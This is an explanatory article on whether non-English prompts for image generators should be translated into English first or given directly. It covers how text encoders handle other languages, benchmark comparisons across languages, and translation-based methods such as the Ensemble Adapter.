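# Translating Prompts into English or Prompting in the Native Language for Image Generation

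## How a prompt becomes an image, and where its language matters

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Most of these models still learn mainly from English, as Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher note in *SoS* (2026), and they tend to follow an English prompt more closely than the same prompt in another language. Someone who writes in Basque or Hindi can either give the generator the original prompt (the direct route, or native-language prompting) or have it translated into English first (the translation route, or translate-then-generate). *NeoBabel* (Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues, 2025), which presents a generator for six languages, describes translating first as the typical way of serving people who don't write in English.

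In most image generators, the language of the prompt has a direct effect only at the start, before anything resembling an image exists.

### From words to vectors

A neural network computes with numbers, so the first step splits the prompt into tokens, which are numbered entries in a fixed list of words and word fragments. Developers usually build the list from strings of letters that occur often in a large body of text. If that text was mostly English, "kitchen" is probably a single entry, while *sukalde*, the Basque word for kitchen, is probably split into a few fragments that mean little by themselves. Splitting a word may lose no information, since the fragments can be rejoined. But the next component must have learned what that sequence of fragments means, and it can only have learned this from text that contained the sequence. Some lists also lack whole scripts, so every word in such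 a script may become the same "unknown" token and lose its meaning. Derakhshani and colleagues avoid this problem by using the unchanged token list of Gemma-2, a multilingual language model.

The text encoder then turns the tokens into the vectors that guide image generation. It assigns each token a vector, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long, and adjusts that vector according to the surrounding tokens, so "low" beside "ceiling" gets different numbers from "low" beside "price". A prompt of M tokens becomes a table with M rows. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind the Stable Diffusion generators, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) pass such a table to their image model. The image model doesn't receive the words themselves, so the prompt can affect the image only through this table.

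### CLIP and the encoders after it

Many generators of the early 2020s used the text half of CLIP, which OpenAI built in January 2021. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, and it learned from images with matching captions. Training takes a batch of N images and their N captions, computes a vector for each, and compares every caption with every image. Write $t_i$ for the vector of caption $i$ and $v_j$ for the vector of image $j$. The loss for caption $i$ is

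$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(t_i, v_i)/h)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(t_i, v_j)/h)}$$

where $h$ is a scaling constant. A second term does the same with images and captions swapped. The loss falls as a caption's vector moves closer to its own image and away from the other N − 1. What the text encoder learns about a word is thus whatever helps to tell that word's pictures from other pictures, and a word that never occurs in the captions gets no such lesson. (Because the pair measures how well a text fits an image, researchers also use CLIP to compute alignment scores, numbers for how well a finished image matches its prompt.)

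OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP advises limiting the model's use to English, because OpenAI did not purposefully train or evaluate it in any other language. The training pairs came largely from the internet and, by OpenAI's account, lean towards richer countries and younger, male users.

Google's Imagen used a different text encoder, T5, a language model trained only on text. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared T5-XXL, the largest version of T5, with CLIP. The two did about equally well on simple captions of everyday photographs. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts with odd combinations, rare words and spatial relations, human raters preferred the T5 images for both fidelity and match to the prompt. Enlarging the text encoder also improved the results much more than enlarging the image model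 did.

Saharia and colleagues froze Imagen's text encoder, T5, leaving its weights unchanged while the image model learned. Imagen's training therefore couldn't change how well T5 handled Persian. Rombach and colleagues had instead trained their encoder together with the image model, so the language of the captions determined what the encoder learned. Either approach can produce an English-centred generator if the encoder's training text or the image captions were mostly English.

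Later generators combined encoders, then replaced them with large language models of the kind that power chatbots. Stable Diffusion 3 uses both CLIP and T5-XXL. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) says CLIP provides a coarse summary of the whole prompt and T5 provides the fine detail, token by token. FLUX.2 uses a Mistral language model of about 24 billion parameters as its encoder, according to *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026). By comparison, the T5-XXL encoder has 4.7 billion parameters and a large version of CLIP's text encoder has 354 million, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025).

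The 2025 comparison found that the output of a language model's last layer, used by itself, steers images worse than T5 does, so size isn't the only thing that matters. More recent designs join the outputs of several layers. *SeFi-Image* (2026) does this with Qwen3-VL, and Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) does it with the 4th, 12th, 18th and 24th layers of GPT-OSS. *SeFi-Image* lists handling both Chinese and English among its reasons for choosing a language model.

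This last change of encoder probably matters most to the choice between translating a prompt into English and writing it in the native language. A large language model has usually been trained on text in many languages before it is used in an image generator. If it gives a French sentence and its English translation similar vectors, an image model trained only on English captions can use the French. Microsoft's team trained *Lens* only on English captions and reports that it also accepts prompts in Chinese and French.

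However, the image model may ignore much of what a strong encoder provides. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* tested this by removing contextual information from the vectors, and concluded that generators often make little use of it. Encoders also pass on the language of a prompt, separately from its meaning. Holtermann and colleagues generated images separately from the vectors at every fourth layer of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky-3. At higher layers, the images increasingly reflected the prompt's language rather than the culture the prompt named, so at least part of the effect of language arises inside the encoder.

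### From vectors to a picture

The image model in most current generators is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. *Lens* takes 20 steps by default. Rombach and colleagues run the process on a compressed version of the image and expand the result at the end, which saves a lot of computation.

The prompt steers, or conditions, every one of these steps. In the design of Rombach and colleagues it does so through cross-attention:

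$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

The model computes the queries $Q$ from the unfinished image, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the encoder's table; $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. As the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, the output is a mix of the text vectors, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with the image features. A region where a ceiling is forming can draw mostly on the vectors for "low" and "ceiling". In Stable Diffusion 3, the image also influences the text vectors, so they change along with it.

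A further device, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the prompt's hold. During training the developers drop the text from some examples, perhaps one in ten, so that the same network also learns to remove noise without a prompt. At each step of generation it then makes two predictions of the noise in the current image $z$, one with the text vectors $c$ and one without. The formula that Saharia and colleagues give for combining them can be rearranged as

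$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z) + w\,[\epsilon(z, c) - \epsilon(z)]$$

The bracketed term is the prompt's entire effect, and a weight $w$ above 1 amplifies it. Higher weights make the image match the text more closely, until the colours turn garish. They also amplify encoding errors. If the vectors for a Basque word lie near those for something unrelated, a higher weight makes the unrelated thing more prominent in the image.

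The starting noise is random, so one prompt can yield many different images. The vectors determine a probability distribution over images, $p(x \mid c)$, and each run of the generator draws one image $x$ from it.

Some generators have no separate text encoder. In *NeoBabel*, a single network processes a sequence of text and image tokens and fills in the image tokens. The notation below still applies if "encoder" means the part of the network's computation that handles the text.

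### The two routes side by side

Let $s$ be the prompt in the user's language, $E$ the text encoder and $T$ a translator into English. The routes are then

- direct: $x \sim p(x \mid E(s))$
- translation: $x \sim p(x \mid E(T(s)))$

Both routes use the same encoder and image model and differ only in the text that enters the encoder, so they can fail in different places. On the direct route, $E(s)$ may lie far from the vectors that would produce what the user meant. On the translation route, the encoder gets English, which it handles well, but $T$ may already have changed the meaning. No later step can detect that mistake, because no step after $T$ receives $s$.

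*Text to Image Generation* (Reviriego and Merino-Gómez, 2022) includes the Basque prompt *sukalde txiki bat sabai baxuarekin*, "a small kitchen with a low ceiling". On the direct route, the tokeniser cuts these five words into fragments, most of which rarely or never appeared in this order in an English-centred encoder's training data. The encoder still returns a table of vectors, with no signal that it has failed. The image model will turn almost any table into a picture, quite possibly a sharp and attractive one with no kitchen in it. All three generators tested in the paper did badly with Basque.

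On the translation route, $T$ returns the English sentence, whose words are familiar to an encoder trained on thousands of captioned images of kitchens. The risk is now mistranslation. *Sabai* can also mean a loft, and a translator that chose that sense would send the encoder "a small kitchen with a low loft". The generator might then accurately draw a loft that the user didn't ask for.

This is an easy case for translation, though, because the prompt began as an English photo caption and so already has an exact English version. Reviriego and Merino-Gómez translated the caption into Basque with Google Translate and had native speakers check the result. A prompt that somebody thinks up in Basque may have no exact English equivalent, and translating it can lose three kinds of meaning.

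The translator may choose the wrong sense of a word. Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues point out in *PaMuk-Bench* (2026) that Romanian *stă* can mean either "sit" or "lie", so an English translation has to specify one posture. The prompt may also contain a culture-specific term, one with no close English equivalent, such as the Dutch *gezellig*, which Derakhshani and colleagues explain as a blend of cosiness, conviviality and belonging. Or the translation may remove the implied setting, the place and culture that a speaker of the language would assume without naming them.

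A better translator doesn't fix the last of these. Suppose one person asks for a small kitchen in Basque and another asks for one in Japanese, and both prompts become the same English sentence. Then $T(s_1) = T(s_2)$, and both people get images from the same distribution. Both translations are correct, but they lose anything that only the choice of language conveyed. The English sentence also brings its own bias, because its vectors reflect the kitchens in the captioned photographs, and CLIP's photographs came disproportionately from richer countries. A translator could add "in Japan", but that would be a guess. *CTA-Flux* (2025), which adapts an English generator to Chinese prompts, argues more broadly that translating first also strips out connotations and symbolic expressions.

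None of this proves that the direct route preserves what translation drops, because $E(s)$ may contain the setting, a stereotype of it, or very little.

### Where translating first came from

Translating prompts into English is an older technique than most of the image generators that now depend on it. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, lists "Translate First Prompting" as perhaps the simplest strategy for using language models in languages other than English, and credits it to 2022 work by Shi and colleagues. The reasoning was that a model trained mostly on English works best in English. Shi and colleagues used a separate machine translation system, while others asked the language model itself to translate. Even for text, the survey found no approach that is always best, and it concluded that neither English nor the language of the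 task is always the better choice for a prompt's instructions.

In the same year, Reviriego and Merino-Gómez proposed the equivalent for images, a module that detects the prompt's language and, if the generator handles that language poorly, translates the prompt into English before generating the image. They compared this with training on captions in every language, which they estimated would enlarge the training data about a hundredfold. With translation, developers could also switch to a better translator at any time without changing the generator. Image generation also avoids the step, often needed in text tasks, of translating the output back into the user's language.

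Users of commercial services may not get to choose between translating a prompt and using their own language, because many services rewrite the prompt with a language model before generating the image. This step is known as prompt revision. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that Imagen and DALL-E 3 returned every revised prompt in English, whatever the original language. Someone who types a Basque prompt into such a service is probably having it translated, even if they believe they are prompting it directly.

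## What goes wrong when an English-centred generator gets another language

On the direct route, the user's sentence goes to the text encoder untranslated. If the encoder learned mostly from English, the sentence can lose some of its meaning at several points before the image model draws anything, and the losses add up.

### From a Hindi word to the wrong vectors

CLIP's text encoder takes at most 77 tokens, and a long Hindi prompt can reach that limit early. The tokeniser starts from single bytes, and its list of tokens reflects mostly English text, so "cat" is one token. The Hindi word for cat, बिल्ली, has six characters of three bytes each and becomes many tokens, up to eighteen in the worst case. If the prompt goes over the limit, its last words never affect the image.

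For most languages, the encoder's training data contained too few captions for it to learn what such a run of fragments means. *Translation-Enhanced Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) identifies the lack of good non-English image-caption pairs as a primary obstacle to research in this area. T5 can learn from text without images, but it still needs text in the relevant language, and *LDGen* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists both CLIP and T5 among the encoders with limited multilingual ability.

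Image search shows most clearly how little CLIP gets from an unfamiliar language, because no image generator affects the results. Gheorghe and colleagues gave CLIP captions in seven languages and had it rank a collection of photographs by how well each one matched. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank. A caption earns 1/2 if the first relevant photograph comes second and 1/1000 if it comes thousandth, and the score is the average over all captions. English captions scored 0.471, French 0.162, Italian 0.106, Danish 0.045, Romanian 0.044, Arabic 0.004 and Hindi 0.001. CLIP's vectors for the Hindi captions therefore contained almost no information about what was in the pictures. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, raised the Hindi score to 0.307 and the Arabic score to 0.342.

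Even with a multilingual encoder, an image model may still fail on prompts in other languages, because it was trained to generate images from the vectors of English captions. If the encoder handles Hindi well but places Hindi sentences in a different region of the vector space, the image model receives vectors unlike any in its training, and that training doesn't determine what it should do with them.

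A second experiment by Gheorghe and colleagues suggests that much of the damage does arise here, between the text and the image model. They left the image model of PixArt-Sigma, a diffusion generator, as it was and adjusted only its text encoder. For a translated prompt $s$ and its English original $s_{\text{en}}$, the training reduced

$$\left\lVert\, \epsilon(z, E'(s)) - \epsilon(z, E(s_{\text{en}})) \,\right\rVert^2$$

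where $E$ is the original encoder, $E'$ the adjusted one, and $\epsilon$ the noise that the image model predicts in the unfinished image $z$. The new encoder thus learned to produce whatever vectors would make the image model behave as it does for the English sentence. With about 6,000 training prompts per language, the alignment score for Hindi went from 6.2 to 23.2, against 26.3 for English. The image model had been able to draw these scenes all along. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, came to a similar view about cultural content: the two generators they analysed had the knowledge, but prompts in other languages didn't activate it.

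The images a generator draws from such misplaced vectors show some patterns. Holtermann and colleagues prompted seven generators in 14 languages for pictures of people, such as "a photo of a German woman", and concluded that an encoder with too little exposure to a language tends to rely on surface cues, meaning the language or script itself. Stable Diffusion put trees into more than 68% of the images it made from Finnish prompts, none of which mentioned a tree. With Kandinsky-3, descriptions of the images for Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and several other languages often contained words such as "butterflies" and "dreamlike". These have no obvious cultural connection, and are more likely what Kandinsky-3 draws when the text vectors carry very little information.

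### The first comparisons, 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Reviriego and Merino-Gómez ran what seems to be the first comparison of several public generators across languages. They gave DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Craiyon five captions of everyday photographs, including one of a small kitchen with a low ceiling, each in English, Spanish, Basque and Latin. They judged the resulting 60 sets of images by eye.

The August 2022 version of Midjourney did reasonably well in English, dropped part of the content of Spanish prompts, and produced images unrelated to Basque and Latin prompts. DALL-E 2 and Craiyon did about as well in Spanish as in English. Both did much worse in Basque and Latin, where Craiyon at best depicted some of the things in the prompt. Reviriego and Merino-Gómez suspected that the training data contained few Basque captions. Latin interested them because the generators had presumably been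 trained on plenty of Spanish, Italian and French, but this didn't enable them to interpret the parent language.

Five prompts are too few to measure the size of a gap, and the comparison is biased toward DALL-E 2 and Craiyon because it shows only the best of DALL-E 2's four images and Craiyon's nine for each prompt, but all four of Midjourney's. It was still informative as a first look, because the failures in Basque were too large for any selection of images to hide.

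*Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (Saxon and Wang, 2023) replaces judging by eye with a procedure called CoCo-CroLa. The procedure assumes that a generator that can't draw a dog when prompted in Japanese can't draw a dog on the moon either, so it tests only 193 tangible nouns, such as "dog", "airplane", "snow" and "ticket". Saxon and Wang translated the list automatically, with some mistakes, into Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Indonesian. They then put each noun into a short template meaning "a photograph of ___" and had nine generators make ten images per noun and language.

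The central score compares images with images, so no model has to interpret the foreign word a second time. If $v_i^{\ell}$ is the CLIP vector of the $i$-th picture for a noun in language $\ell$, and $v_j^{\text{en}}$ that of the $j$-th picture for the same noun in English, then

$$X_c = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos\left(v_i^{\ell},\, v_j^{\text{en}}\right)$$

With ten pictures on each side, the score is the average of 100 comparisons. A high score means that the foreign word produces the same sort of picture as the English word. English scores below 1 because ten pictures of dogs differ among themselves, so the fair comparison for each generator is with its own English score. The table gives averages over all nouns, multiplied by 100.

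| Generator | English | Spanish | German | Indonesian | Chinese | Japanese | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E Mega | 81 | 65 | 64 | 51 | 29 | 32 | 28 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 76 | 54 | 51 | 37 | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 36 |
| AltDiffusion | 64 | 59 | 49 | 43 | 55 | 55 | 38 |
| CogView2 (compared with its Chinese images) | 37 | 42 | 39 | 42 | 62 | 40 | 38 |

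Hebrew had the lowest average score across the nine generators, at 31. It has the least training text of the seven languages and a script that none of the others use. AltDiffusion, whose developers trained its text encoder on several languages, had the best overall average. It did far better in Chinese and Japanese than Stable Diffusion 2, the model it was based on, but its English score was lower, at 64 compared with 76.

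The row for CogView2 is perhaps the most instructive. CogView2's developers trained it on Chinese, and it handles English as badly as an English-centred generator handles Chinese. So English has an advantage in most generators only because most developers trained them on it.

Saxon and Wang sorted the failures into three kinds. Sometimes a word produced a jumble of unrelated pictures. Sometimes it consistently produced the same wrong thing. In the small open DALL-E models, the Japanese word for "airplane" reliably gave green landscapes, and the word for "dog" gave people. Sometimes different words in a language all produced one kind of picture. DALL-E 2 produced desert or Mediterranean scenery for the Hebrew word for "eye", and several generators drew vaguely Israeli-looking outdoor scenes whether the Hebrew word meant dog, airplane or face. Saxon and Wang attribute this to the small sample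 of Hebrew in the training data. If the few Hebrew captions mostly accompanied views of Israel, an encoder could learn little more from them than to associate Hebrew text with those views.

CoCo-CroLa has a separate distinctiveness score to catch this last kind of failure. It measures how much the pictures for one noun resemble those for other nouns in the same language. Without it, a generator could look consistent by drawing the same desert every time. Hebrew stood out on this score too.

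Saxon and Wang checked whether the single-noun results predicted anything about real prompts, using two sentences, "a bird using a keyboard in the snow" and "a dog made of fire standing on the moon", in three languages and on three generators. Wherever a generator had failed on one of the nouns, it also failed to include that thing in the composite picture. The trial was small, and the prediction holds only for failures. A generator that can draw a bird, a keyboard and snow may still fail to show the bird using the keyboard.

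### Why some prompts work all the same

Craiyon, formerly called DALL-E Mini, was trained only on English data, at least officially. Yet it drew good pictures from Spanish prompts in 2022, and in CoCo-CroLa it scored 59 in Spanish, 49 in Indonesian and 33 in Chinese. The amount of text in the world can't explain these differences, because Chinese has far more speakers and text than Indonesian.

Spelling can explain much of this. Spanish, German and Indonesian use the Latin alphabet, and many of their nouns look like the English ones. "Pizza" is the same word in Spanish, and Saxon and Wang show that Stable Diffusion 2 handled the Indonesian *gitar* ("guitar") well. An encoder that cuts such a word into fragments may still produce vectors close to those of the English word, and English captions contain many misspellings, which would have trained it to tolerate some differences in spelling.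 Across all the generators, a noun that worked in Spanish tended to work in German and Indonesian too, but the link between Spanish and Japanese was much weaker.

Loanwords can help an English-centred generator get part of a prompt right. One of the Basque sentences in the 2022 comparison is *elefante talde bat ur zingiratsuetan ibiltzen*, "a group of elephants walking in muddy water". A generator might well get the elephants from *elefante*, but *ur zingiratsuetan* gives an English-centred encoder no help with the muddy water. Such errors are easy to miss, because a picture with elephants in it looks right to anyone who doesn't check the rest. Resemblance to English can also lead to the wrong image. German *Rock* means "skirt", but an English-centred generator given only that word will probably draw stone or a guitarist.

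Japanese needs another explanation, because it shares no spelling with English. In Stable Diffusion 2, the Japanese word for "snow" scored 0.81 on the cross-language measure, nearly the same as the English word at 0.85. The Japanese word for "keyboard" scored 0.80, but those for "moon" and "fire" scored under 0.30. "Keyboard" is a loanword from English, but it looks nothing like the original in Japanese characters. The most likely source is stray Japanese captions in the training data. Collections of images from the web are never purely English unless somebody filters them, and Saxon and Wang list DALL-E 2 as having had no language filter. Some Japanese words must have appeared with pictures often enough for an encoder to learn them, while others did not. The learned words follow no obvious pattern, so a user has no way of knowing which ones they are.

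A language's alphabet is not a reliable guide to how it will affect the image. Finnish uses Latin letters, yet Holtermann and colleagues found it among the languages that most strongly pulled FLUX.1, a 2024 generator, away from the content of the prompt. They also compared languages by how this effect varied across cultures and generators. Italian and Spanish showed similar patterns (a correlation of 0.7), as did Chinese and Korean, which have different scripts. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, but their correlation was only 0.3.

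### The gap in 2026

Much of this evidence concerns generators that few people still use. For newer ones, the most detailed figures come from Gheorghe and colleagues, who gave open generators the same 2,080 prompts in seven languages. The prompts are mostly plain photo captions, so they test ordinary objects and scenes rather than the harder cultural cases. The table shows alignment scores without any extra training; higher is better.

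| Generator | English | French | Italian | Danish | Romanian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 27.1 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 26.3 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 19.2 | 17.7 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Scale-RAE | 26.6 | 23.5 | 21.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 12.3 | 11.4 |

Prompting in French lowers the score by a couple of points, while Arabic and Hindi prompts cause a severe drop. French shares much of its vocabulary with English and is also common on the web, so it's unclear from these scores how much of its advantage comes from similar spelling and how much from stray French captions in the training data. Danish is more closely related to English than French is, yet it does clearly worse, which suggests that how closely two languages are related matters less than either spelling or stray captions.

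In English, Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a much better generator than the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and beats it on all four measures used by Gheorghe and colleagues. In Hindi, its alignment score is only slightly higher, at 7.4 compared with 5.8.

Scale-RAE processes text with a Qwen language model, which learned from many languages, instead of a CLIP or T5 encoder. Hindi scores higher in it than in the other two generators but still gets less than half the English score. A multilingual language model is therefore not enough by itself. After Gheorghe and colleagues adjusted the Qwen model to make its output for a translated prompt resemble its output for the English one, Hindi reached 25.0 and Arabic 25.2. So the language model could distinguish the Hindi sentences well enough, but its unadjusted output wasn't in a form that the image model could use. Microsoft's claim that *Lens* accepts Chinese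 and French after training on English captions alone may well be right, and the French score here fits it. But the Hindi and Arabic scores are a good reason not to extend that claim to every language a chatbot can handle.

The leading commercial generators appear to have less trouble, at least with Chinese. Tongyi Lab's *Beyond Basic Generation* ranks current generators with both Chinese and English prompts and finds the same five at the top in both languages, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Qwen Image 2.0 Pro. GPT Image 2 leads by roughly five points in each. Tongyi belongs to Alibaba, which also makes Qwen Image and the language model used as the automatic judge, though the lab reports that the judge's scores agree closely with those of human experts. More importantly, the ranking can stay the same even if every generator scores lower in Chinese. And if a service rewrites prompts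 before generating images, its Chinese results may not test direct prompting in Chinese.

*On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (August 2026) introduces LingT2I, a benchmark with 33,000 prompts that covers ten languages. It finds inequality between the languages, even though all ten are widely used. The benchmark measures both the content of the picture and the text drawn inside it. The trade-offs between these measures vary with the language, so a single "multilingual" score would hide many of the differences.

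Writing text inside a picture, such as the name on a shop sign, is a separate problem from drawing the right content. A generator can draw a cat from the meaning of the word, but to write "cat" on a sign it needs the spelling, which a token for the whole word doesn't reveal. Single bytes are useful here because they preserve the spelling, even though they are unhelpful for meaning. *Glyph-ByT5-v2* (2024) introduced a text encoder designed for accurate spelling in about ten languages, and reported that DALL-E 3 and Ideogram 1.0 still struggled with text in languages other than English.

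Mistakes of this kind are also harder to notice. Arabic text can look convincing to someone who doesn't read Arabic even when it is the wrong word or not a word at all. Cheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *MultiTextEdit* that existing tests of text editing in images often confuse looking plausible with being correct, and that nearly all of them centre on English. Their test has 3,600 editing tasks in 12 languages. The language versions of each task share the same underlying picture, so differences in the results come from the language and not the scene.

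## What translating first gains, and what it costs to run

In Gheorghe and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 27.1 on English prompts and 7.4 on the Hindi versions. Translating the Hindi prompts into English might not raise the score to 27.1, because that score came from the original English captions, and a translation would be worded differently, perhaps less clearly or exactly. Translating first is worthwhile only if the points lost to translation are fewer than the gap between the English and Hindi scores.

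### Three uses for a translator

In *Translation-Enhanced Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation*, Yaoyiran Li, Ching-Yun Chang and colleagues ran one of the first experiments to try both routes on the same image generator. They compared three methods, all of them already standard in research on text:

- Translate Test is the translation route. Developers train the generator on English captions, and a translator turns each prompt into English when the user submits it.
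- Zero-Shot Transfer is the direct route with no preparation. The same English-trained generator gets the original prompt and relies on a multilingual text encoder to give it vectors close to those of the English equivalent. "Zero-shot" means that the generator saw no training captions in that language.
- Translate Train uses the translator before training instead. Developers translate all the English captions into, say, Chinese and train a new generator on them. Users then prompt it directly in Chinese.

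The generator, mLAFITE, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to produce images that a second network will classify as real. It produces an image in one pass, whereas a diffusion model removes noise step by step. Li, Chang and colleagues chose a GAN because it is faster to train and test than a diffusion model. They used mCLIP as the text encoder, an existing version of CLIP trained to give similar vectors to equivalent sentences in 68 languages. They trained mLAFITE on about 75,000 photographs with five English captions each.

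The main test prompts were Chinese captions for 6,748 photographs, German captions for 19,014 and Finnish captions for 18,000. People wrote the Chinese and German captions by describing the photographs in their own language, and the Finnish ones came from the web. None were translated from English captions, which would have introduced its own bias.

The score was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a collection of generated images differs from a collection of real photographs. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector. If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the real photographs, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those for the generated images, then

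$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. But the FID has a serious weakness for this purpose, because it doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt. Shuffling the pictures among the prompts would leave the FID unchanged.

### A near tie between the routes

| Method | Chinese | German | Finnish |
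|---|---|---|---|
| English captions written by people | 14.35 | 16.68 | – |
| Translate Train (with Marian, the best of four translators) | 14.64 | – | – |
| Zero-Shot Transfer | 15.57 | 16.98 | 25.78 |
| Translate Test with Amazon Translate | 15.64 | 17.03 | 26.67 |
| Translate Test with Marian | 15.90 | 17.31 | 27.23 |

The first row estimates the best score a translation could reach, using English captions that people wrote for the same photographs. Translate Train came closest to that score, followed by the direct route (Zero-Shot Transfer) and then the translation route (Translate Test). Li, Chang and colleagues concluded that Zero-Shot Transfer generally does better than Translate Test.

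For most of these languages, it would be fairer to say that the direct route works about as well as translating first. Its lead over translating with Amazon's commercial translator was only 0.07 in Chinese and 0.05 in German. When the team repeated the training and scoring of a related model, 21 results had a standard deviation of 0.04, so leads this small could be chance. Only the Finnish lead, 0.89, is clearly larger than this variation.

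A smaller test in Spanish, Indonesian, Japanese, Russian and Turkish also gave nearly equal results, with average FIDs of 30.80 for the direct route and 30.82 for Amazon's translations. Translating did better in Spanish and Japanese, and the direct route did better in the other three. The test used only about 2,000 photographs per language, fewer than the 5,000 the team considered the minimum for a reliable FID.

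The near tie also depends on mCLIP. Its developers had trained it for this job, so the direct route had about the best conditions available in 2023. With the original CLIP, the direct route would have done far worse, while the translation route would still have sent the encoder English. The experiment therefore supports the direct route only for generators with a good multilingual encoder, and provides little evidence about English-centred ones.

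It is also hard to say how much meaning the translations lost. Amazon's translations from Chinese scored 1.29 worse than human-written English captions. Li, Chang and colleagues attribute this gap to translation errors and to "translationese", the stilted style of translated text. But the direct route, which involved no translation, also scored 1.22 worse. Part of both gaps may come from differences between the captions. The English ones came from the same collection as mLAFITE's training captions and shared their style, while other people wrote the Chinese ones and may have mentioned different things.

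### How much the translator matters

For Chinese, the team tried four translators and scored each with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one (higher is better).

| Translator | BLEU, Chinese to English | FID, Translate Test | BLEU, English to Chinese | FID, Translate Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Translate | 30.95 | 15.64 | 42.23 | 14.87 |
| mBART50 | 26.32 | 16.38 | 32.77 | 14.98 |
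| Marian | 25.11 | 15.90 | 32.50 | 14.64 |
| M2M100 | 22.65 | 17.26 | 33.73 | 15.28 |

In Translate Test, the best and worst translators were 1.62 apart, so the choice of translator mattered much more than the choice between a good translation and the original Chinese. In Translate Train, they were only 0.64 apart, probably because there are more than 300,000 training captions, and if one mistranslates a word, most of the others may still use it correctly. In Translate Test, a mistake affects the only sentence the generator gets.

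BLEU doesn't fully predict which translator will lead to the best images. Marian had a lower BLEU score than mBART50 in both directions but led to better images in both. Li, Chang and colleagues suspect this is because mCLIP was trained on Marian's translations, so the encoder was already adapted to Marian's phrasing. If so, a service should test translators with its own image generator before choosing one, because the translator with the best general translation score may not give the best images.

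Translate Train had the best results, but it needs a new generator for every language, and the cost limited testing to Chinese. NeoBabel applies much the same idea on a larger scale, since most of its non-English captions are machine translations from English, but it trains one generator for all its languages.

### Combining the original with several translations

One translation may contain a mistake that another doesn't. Li, Chang and colleagues therefore built the Ensemble Adapter, a small network between the text encoder and the image generator that combines the original prompt with several English translations. They took the idea from speech recognition, where a system can use several possible transcriptions of a recording instead of only the first.

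Marian first produces 12 different English translations of the prompt. The encoder, mCLIP, then turns the original into one vector, $h^0$, and the translations into the vectors $h^1$ to $h^{12}$. The adapter works out how each translation differs from the original and gives each difference a weight $s_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. Leaving out some rescaling and a learned adjustment to the differences, it sends the image generator

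$$\tilde{h} = (1-\alpha)\,h^0 + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{12} s_i\,(h^i - h^0)$$

The team set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so the original prompt still has the most influence, and found that higher values made the images worse. Training leaves the encoder and the image generator unchanged. For each language, the adapter adds about 656,000 parameters, or 0.1% of the whole system. It needs images with captions in that language, about 10,000 in these tests.

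| Method | Chinese | German | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, no extra training | 15.57 | 16.98 | 25.78 |
| Plain average of the original and its translations | 16.47 | 17.70 | 27.67 |
| Image generator trained further on native captions | 15.23 | 16.28 | 17.69 |
| Ensemble Adapter | 14.52 | 16.26 | 21.90 |
| Ensemble Adapter and further training | 15.14 | 16.12 | 17.38 |

Averaging the vectors made the images worse than using the original prompt alone, so the gain comes from what the adapter learns, not just from having more sentences. In Chinese, the adapter scored 14.52, slightly better than Translate Train and only 0.17 worse than the English captions.

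The Chinese result is the most informative because its test photographs came from the same collection as mLAFITE's training photographs. The German and Finnish photographs came from elsewhere, so training on them also taught the system what such photographs look like. This is probably why the adapter's score with German captions (16.26) was better than the score with English captions (16.68). In Finnish, further training of the image generator lowered the FID from 25.78 to 17.69 without any translations, and adding the adapter lowered it by only 0.31 more.

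Most of the gain in Chinese came with the first translation. The FID was 14.90 with one translation, 14.65 with four, 14.68 with eight and 14.52 with twelve. Anyone with limited computing power could therefore use one or a few translations and keep much of the benefit.

It is less clear how the adapter uses the translations. For a German prompt about a brown dog going for a walk in a meadow, it gave 57% of the weight to a rambling translation that begins "I think he'd be able to walk in the meadow", and almost none to "A brown dog walking in the meadow". Li, Chang and colleagues looked for a pattern in the weights and found none. So the adapter probably doesn't work by picking out the best translation, even though that was the appeal of the idea.

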